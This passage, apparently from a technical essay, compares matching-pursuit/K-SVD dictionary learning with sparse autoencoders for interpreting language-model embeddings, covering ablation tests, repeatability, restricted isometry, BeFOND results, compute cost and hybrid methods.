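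Smith closely examined one feature and found that the two methods' coefficients were highly correlated when the feature was strongly present but barely correlated when it was weak. He doesn't know whether the weak coefficients are noise or real features that the methods detect differently. If this pattern holds for other features, the objection applies mostly to weak coefficients, and strong ones are safe to interpret with either method.

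An experiment on the model itself could settle the question:

1. Code a large set of embeddings with matching pursuit, and train a one-pass encoder to predict these codes.
2. Collect the disputed cases, where pursuit gives an atom a sizeable coefficient but the encoder gives it none.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the embedding, run the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change.
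4. As a control, subtract an equally long vector along an atom that neither method uses but that has a similar inner product with the embedding.
5. Repeat step 3 for cases where both methods agree on a coefficient of the same size.

If the model can't use information that only the search finds, changing the disputed atoms should have no more effect than changing the controls. If the effects are close to those in the agreed cases, the objection doesn't hold for that model and layer. Removing a feature is a better test than adding one, because adding an artificially strong direction may change the model's output even if that direction normally has no effect.

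Nobody seems to have published this experiment for K-SVD. The closest evidence comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that edits coefficients and checks the model's answers. With 16,384 atoms, the iterative method BeFOND scored 0.76 for changing the intended fact and 0.81 for leaving other facts alone. The best SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained on the same data scored about 0.70 and 0.77. These results contradict the broad claim that features from an iterative method have little to do with the model's computation. They don't settle the narrower question about weak features, because RAVEL learns which atoms to edit and can avoid any that have no effect.

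### Repeatability and the restricted isometry measure

If two training runs on the same data explain an embedding with different atoms, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested for such disagreement by training SAEs with several random seeds. They paired the atoms of two runs by cosine similarity, then compared the codes for the same inputs. They measured overlap as the number of atoms both codes use divided by the number at least one uses.

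The codes were computed both with the SAE's encoder and with OMP on the same atoms. The table gives the results for AbsTopK SAEs, whose signed codes most resemble K-SVD's. All the dictionaries have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The artificial data are exact sparse sums of known atoms, which are either random or clustered.

| Data | Similarity of paired atoms | Overlap with encoder | Overlap with OMP |
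|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random atoms | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Artificial, clustered atoms | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| DINOv2-B image patches | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |

On artificial data, OMP is far more repeatable than the encoder. With k = 40, two OMP codes share about 38 of their 40 atoms (an overlap of 0.914), compared with 26 for the encoder. On Pythia-160M, the encoder is more repeatable, with about 31 shared atoms compared with 23 for OMP.

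One likely reason is that real embeddings are not exact sparse sums, so the later steps of a search choose between many atoms that fit the residual almost equally well. Each choice changes the residual for the next step. Paired atoms with a similarity of 0.873 still differ by about 29 degrees, which is enough to change many of these choices. An encoder scores each atom directly from the embedding, so one changed choice has less effect on the others.

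The disagreements probably involve mostly small coefficients. On Pythia-160M, the average difference between two OMP codes was only 29% of the length of a code, even though more than 40% of their atoms differed. For the encoder, the difference was 21%. This fits Smith's observation about weak features and is a good reason to base an interpretation on an embedding's largest coefficients.

All the atoms came from SAEs, so the experiment doesn't measure the stability of K-SVD itself. K-SVD fits its atoms to pursuit codes, which might make those codes more repeatable.

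Nelson and colleagues also prove that stable atoms are not enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using different atoms. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring that, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code x. The reconstruction must have nearly the same length as the code, so no small group of atoms can nearly cancel out. To guarantee unique codes with k coefficients, the condition has to hold for groups of 2k atoms, because the difference between two codes can use that many.

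Nobody can check every such group in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only groups that occur in practice. For a set S of atoms, they form the matrix of inner products G and compute

R(S) = (sum of the squared entries of G)/|S| − 1.

For atoms of length one, this is the sum of an atom's squared inner products with the other atoms in S, averaged over all the atoms in S. It is 0 if the atoms are all at right angles to each other. For programming and coffee, whose inner product is 0.6, it is (1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.36)/2 − 1 = 0.36. Unlike coherence, it isn't affected by two similar atoms that are never candidates for the same embedding.

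For each embedding, Nelson and colleagues choose the 2k atoms with the largest encoder scores. K-SVD has no encoder, but we can use inner products instead:

```python
k = 20
y = Y[:, 0]                                # one embedding
S = np.argsort(-np.abs(D.T @ y))[:2 * k]   # the 2k atoms that match it best
G = D[:, S].T @ D[:, S]
R = (G ** 2).sum() / len(S) - 1            # average this over many embeddings
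```

On this measure, random atoms score about (2k − 1)/d, which is 0.10 in Nelson and colleagues' setting and 0.017 for Gemma-2-2B with k = 20. Their signed SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183. Adding a training penalty on the measure lowered the score to 0.114 and raised OMP's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, but it also lowered the encoder's overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. A better-conditioned dictionary therefore makes a search more repeatable, but still less repeatable than the original encoder.

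### Whether better codes give better features

Replacing a trained encoder with an iterative search such as pursuit usually improves reconstruction. In Smith's tests on a one-layer language model, pursuit recovered clearly more of the model's loss than the SAE's own encoder did at the same sparsity. Pursuit with random atoms did very badly, so the learned atoms mattered. This makes it less likely that the search alone explains DB-KSVD's loss-recovered score.

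Smith also found that atoms from an SAE with about 99 active features per token gave the best results even when pursuit used far fewer. He saw similar results in larger models. We can easily try the same thing with K-SVD by learning the atoms with one value of k and coding new embeddings with a smaller one.

Better reconstruction has not reliably led to better features. Vafaii and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) kept an SAE's atoms but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This failed to close the gap in recovering the true features, so they concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) refined the codes of a BatchTopK SAE, which improved its reconstructions but hardly changed its probing scores. On Pythia-160M, however, they found that iterative coding made edits to the model more effective overall.

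*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) introduced matching-pursuit SAEs, which run matching pursuit during training as well as at inference. Each step works on the residual left by the previous steps, so the method can first choose an atom for a general concept and then one for a more specific concept within it. The user can also change k, the number of steps, after training.

On artificial data, matching-pursuit SAEs outperform other methods when features overlap strongly. Vafaii and colleagues compared several methods on data with 16,384 known features, using 4,096 atoms, and measured the average similarity between learned and true directions. As they reduced the data from 768 to 256 dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAE's score fell from 0.71 to 0.68, while the BatchTopK SAE's fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

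With one atom per true feature and 768 dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAE scored 0.81, compared with 0.54 for BatchTopK. Keeping BatchTopK's atoms active and making other changes to its training raised its score to 0.81 as well. Much of the original difference therefore came from how BatchTopK used its atoms during training, not from an unavoidable weakness of its encoder.

Results on language models are less favourable. David Chanin, a co-author of Vafaii and colleagues, trained matching-pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in 2025. Vafaii and colleagues report that these SAEs reconstructed embeddings better than ordinary SAEs but did worse on sparse probing and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for interpretability. Choi and colleagues also found low probing scores for the same method on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small.

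Nelson and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave an SAE an encoder with five refinement steps. On artificial data with random atoms, two runs produced almost identical codes, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the new encoder reduced the squared error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.526 to 0.375. Sparse probing accuracy stayed at 0.91, but the score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

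These results suggest that a more accurate search mainly helps when the data are sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms. On language models, it lowers reconstruction error but often doesn't make the atoms better at identifying concepts.

### Are both methods near a limit?

The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that the similar scores of DB-KSVD and SAEs may mean that both are close to the theoretical limits of the problem. The two methods optimise their dictionaries in completely different ways, so it would be a coincidence if both fell short of those limits by about the same amount.

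But they could also agree because they share an objective. Both look for sparse codes that minimise reconstruction error, so both may reach a limit of that objective rather than a limit on which features can be found. Mencattini and colleagues point out that the usual objective treats image patches as independent, so shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the loss. The same is true of K-SVD. Their modified SAE changes that objective, and its atoms matched visual concepts better despite worse reconstruction.

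BeFOND is a more direct test because it uses the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares it with the SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained, the best Gemma Scope SAE of each width, and another iterative method.

| Method | Probing, 16,384 atoms | Probing, 524,288 atoms | RAVEL, 16,384 atoms | RAVEL, 524,288 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.743 |
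| Best Gemma Scope SAE | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field method | 0.761 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.827 |

BeFOND leads on RAVEL at every width, including 16,384 atoms, the size of the larger DB-KSVD dictionary. It leads the Gemma Scope SAEs in single-atom probing only at 131,072 atoms or more. It keeps improving as the dictionary grows, while the SAEs improve much less. The SAEs' results were therefore not the best achievable for this layer, at least on RAVEL.

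This doesn't prove that K-SVD could do better under the DB-KSVD study's conditions. Vafaii and colleagues whitened the embeddings, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance, and trained on 50 million tokens, about 19 times as many as DB-KSVD used. BeFOND also has no fixed k.

The number of active atoms makes a large difference on RAVEL. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 atoms, the score rises from 0.60 with 22 active atoms to 0.70 with 82 and 0.75 with 445. DB-KSVD used between 20 and 80 active atoms. It may be close to a performance limit for codes that sparse, but performing similarly to SAEs is weak evidence for this, especially because several of the tests barely distinguish good dictionaries from average ones.

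Like BeFOND, the mean-field method infers each code iteratively, but it learns the atoms with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. It does worse than the SAEs in every column, so iterative inference alone can't explain BeFOND's success.

BeFOND treats each feature as present or absent and stores a probability rᵢ for each atom. It computes this probability from a number uᵢ, with large values giving probabilities near 1. Leaving out the scaling for noise, each step changes uᵢ in proportion to

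⟨dᵢ, y⟩ − Σ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩rⱼ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰),

where the sum covers all the other atoms. The first term is the atom's match with the embedding. The second subtracts whatever the other atoms already explain, the third stops an atom from becoming active on a weak match, and the last keeps uᵢ close to a reference value uᵢ⁰. Matching pursuit also subtracts what other atoms explain, but it never drops an atom. BeFOND can make an atom likely at first and reject it later.

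To learn the atoms, BeFOND calculates the best dictionary for the current probabilities, using a formula much like MOD's, and moves part of the way towards it. Ordinary gradient descent improves an atom at a rate proportional to how often its feature occurs, so the atom for a feature found in one token per 100,000 would improve 10,000 times more slowly than the atom for a feature found in one token per ten. Under simplifying assumptions, both atoms would improve at the same rate with BeFOND's rule.

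K-SVD doesn't slow down for rare features either, but it fits them poorly when it runs on batches. Moving each atom only part of the way towards the SVD's solution would average its updates over several batches. This change would be easy to test in DB-KSVD.

### The cost of coding new embeddings

A trained SAE encodes an embedding with about dm multiplications. Matching pursuit needs k times as many if it recomputes every inner product at each step, but only (d + k)m if it looks up precomputed inner products between atoms. The table gives the number of multiplications per embedding for Gemma-2-2B with k = 20.

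| Atoms | Trained encoder | Pursuit with stored inner products | Pursuit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.4 million | 9.5 million | 190 million |
| 16,384 | 38 million | 38 million | 750 million |
| 524,288 | 1.2 billion | needs 1.1 TB of memory | 24 billion |

At the dictionary sizes used with DB-KSVD, the search takes only about 1% more multiplications than the encoder. Computing the stored matrix for 4,096 atoms takes as much work as running the encoder on 4,096 embeddings, but we only need to do it once per dictionary.

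The search is still slower in practice, because its steps have to run one after another and each finds the largest of m numbers. If coding takes half the time of each published DB-KSVD iteration, 128 virtual processors code about 24,000 embeddings per second with 4,096 atoms and k = 20. At that rate, a million embeddings take less than a minute, which is fast enough for research. A billion would take about 12 hours, so an encoder is the better choice for monitoring every token of a widely used model.

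OMP is harder to run on a GPU because it solves a least-squares problem each time it chooses an atom. Smith instead uses gradient pursuit, which chooses atoms in the same way but then adjusts the coefficients of all the chosen atoms with a single gradient step. The gradient consists of inner products that the algorithm has already computed, and a short formula gives the best step size, so the method needs only matrix products.

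Another option is to reduce the computation needed to compare the residual with each atom. Mendoza-Smith allows each atom only a few non-zero coordinates, at positions fixed at random before training. In the most compressed version for Qwen2.5-3B, each atom has 7 non-zero coordinates instead of 2,048. Comparing the residual with every atom then takes 293 times fewer multiplications, so even 20 rounds of comparison take less computation than one pass through an ordinary encoder. However, this version is less accurate, retaining only 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered.

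Training BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as training a BatchTopK SAE. Each refinement step uses at least as much compute as an encoder pass, and the main results use ten steps. Probing accuracy peaks within the first few steps, but RAVEL scores generally improve with more.

### Hybrids

The simplest hybrid, which Smith tested, trains an ordinary SAE and uses pursuit only to code new embeddings. It works with any published SAE and lets researchers compare dictionaries without the influence of their encoders. He doesn't recommend pursuit as a general replacement for the encoder without a closer study of how interpretable its codes are.

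A second kind of method keeps the search during training but replaces K-SVD's atom update with small gradient steps, as Zhao and colleagues do to compress a language model's stored vectors. They first tried SAEs but found that training the encoder and atoms together could be unstable and gave poor reconstructions when only a few coefficients were allowed. Their pursuit search never chooses the same atom twice, and they train a separate dictionary for each layer and type of vector.

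This approach should suit rare concepts better than K-SVD's batch updates and doesn't need large error matrices, but it probably needs more data. Zhao and colleagues measured compression and the model's accuracy, so their results don't show whether the atoms are interpretable. Matching-pursuit SAEs are hybrids of the same kind, and their probing scores are weak.

The reverse combination is to learn the atoms with K-SVD and then train an encoder to imitate the pursuit codes. Gregor and LeCun showed in 2010 that a network with a few refinement steps can learn to approximate an iterative sparse coder. Such an encoder would make large-scale monitoring take less compute, and we could use its errors to identify the disputed features needed to test the "too strong" objection.
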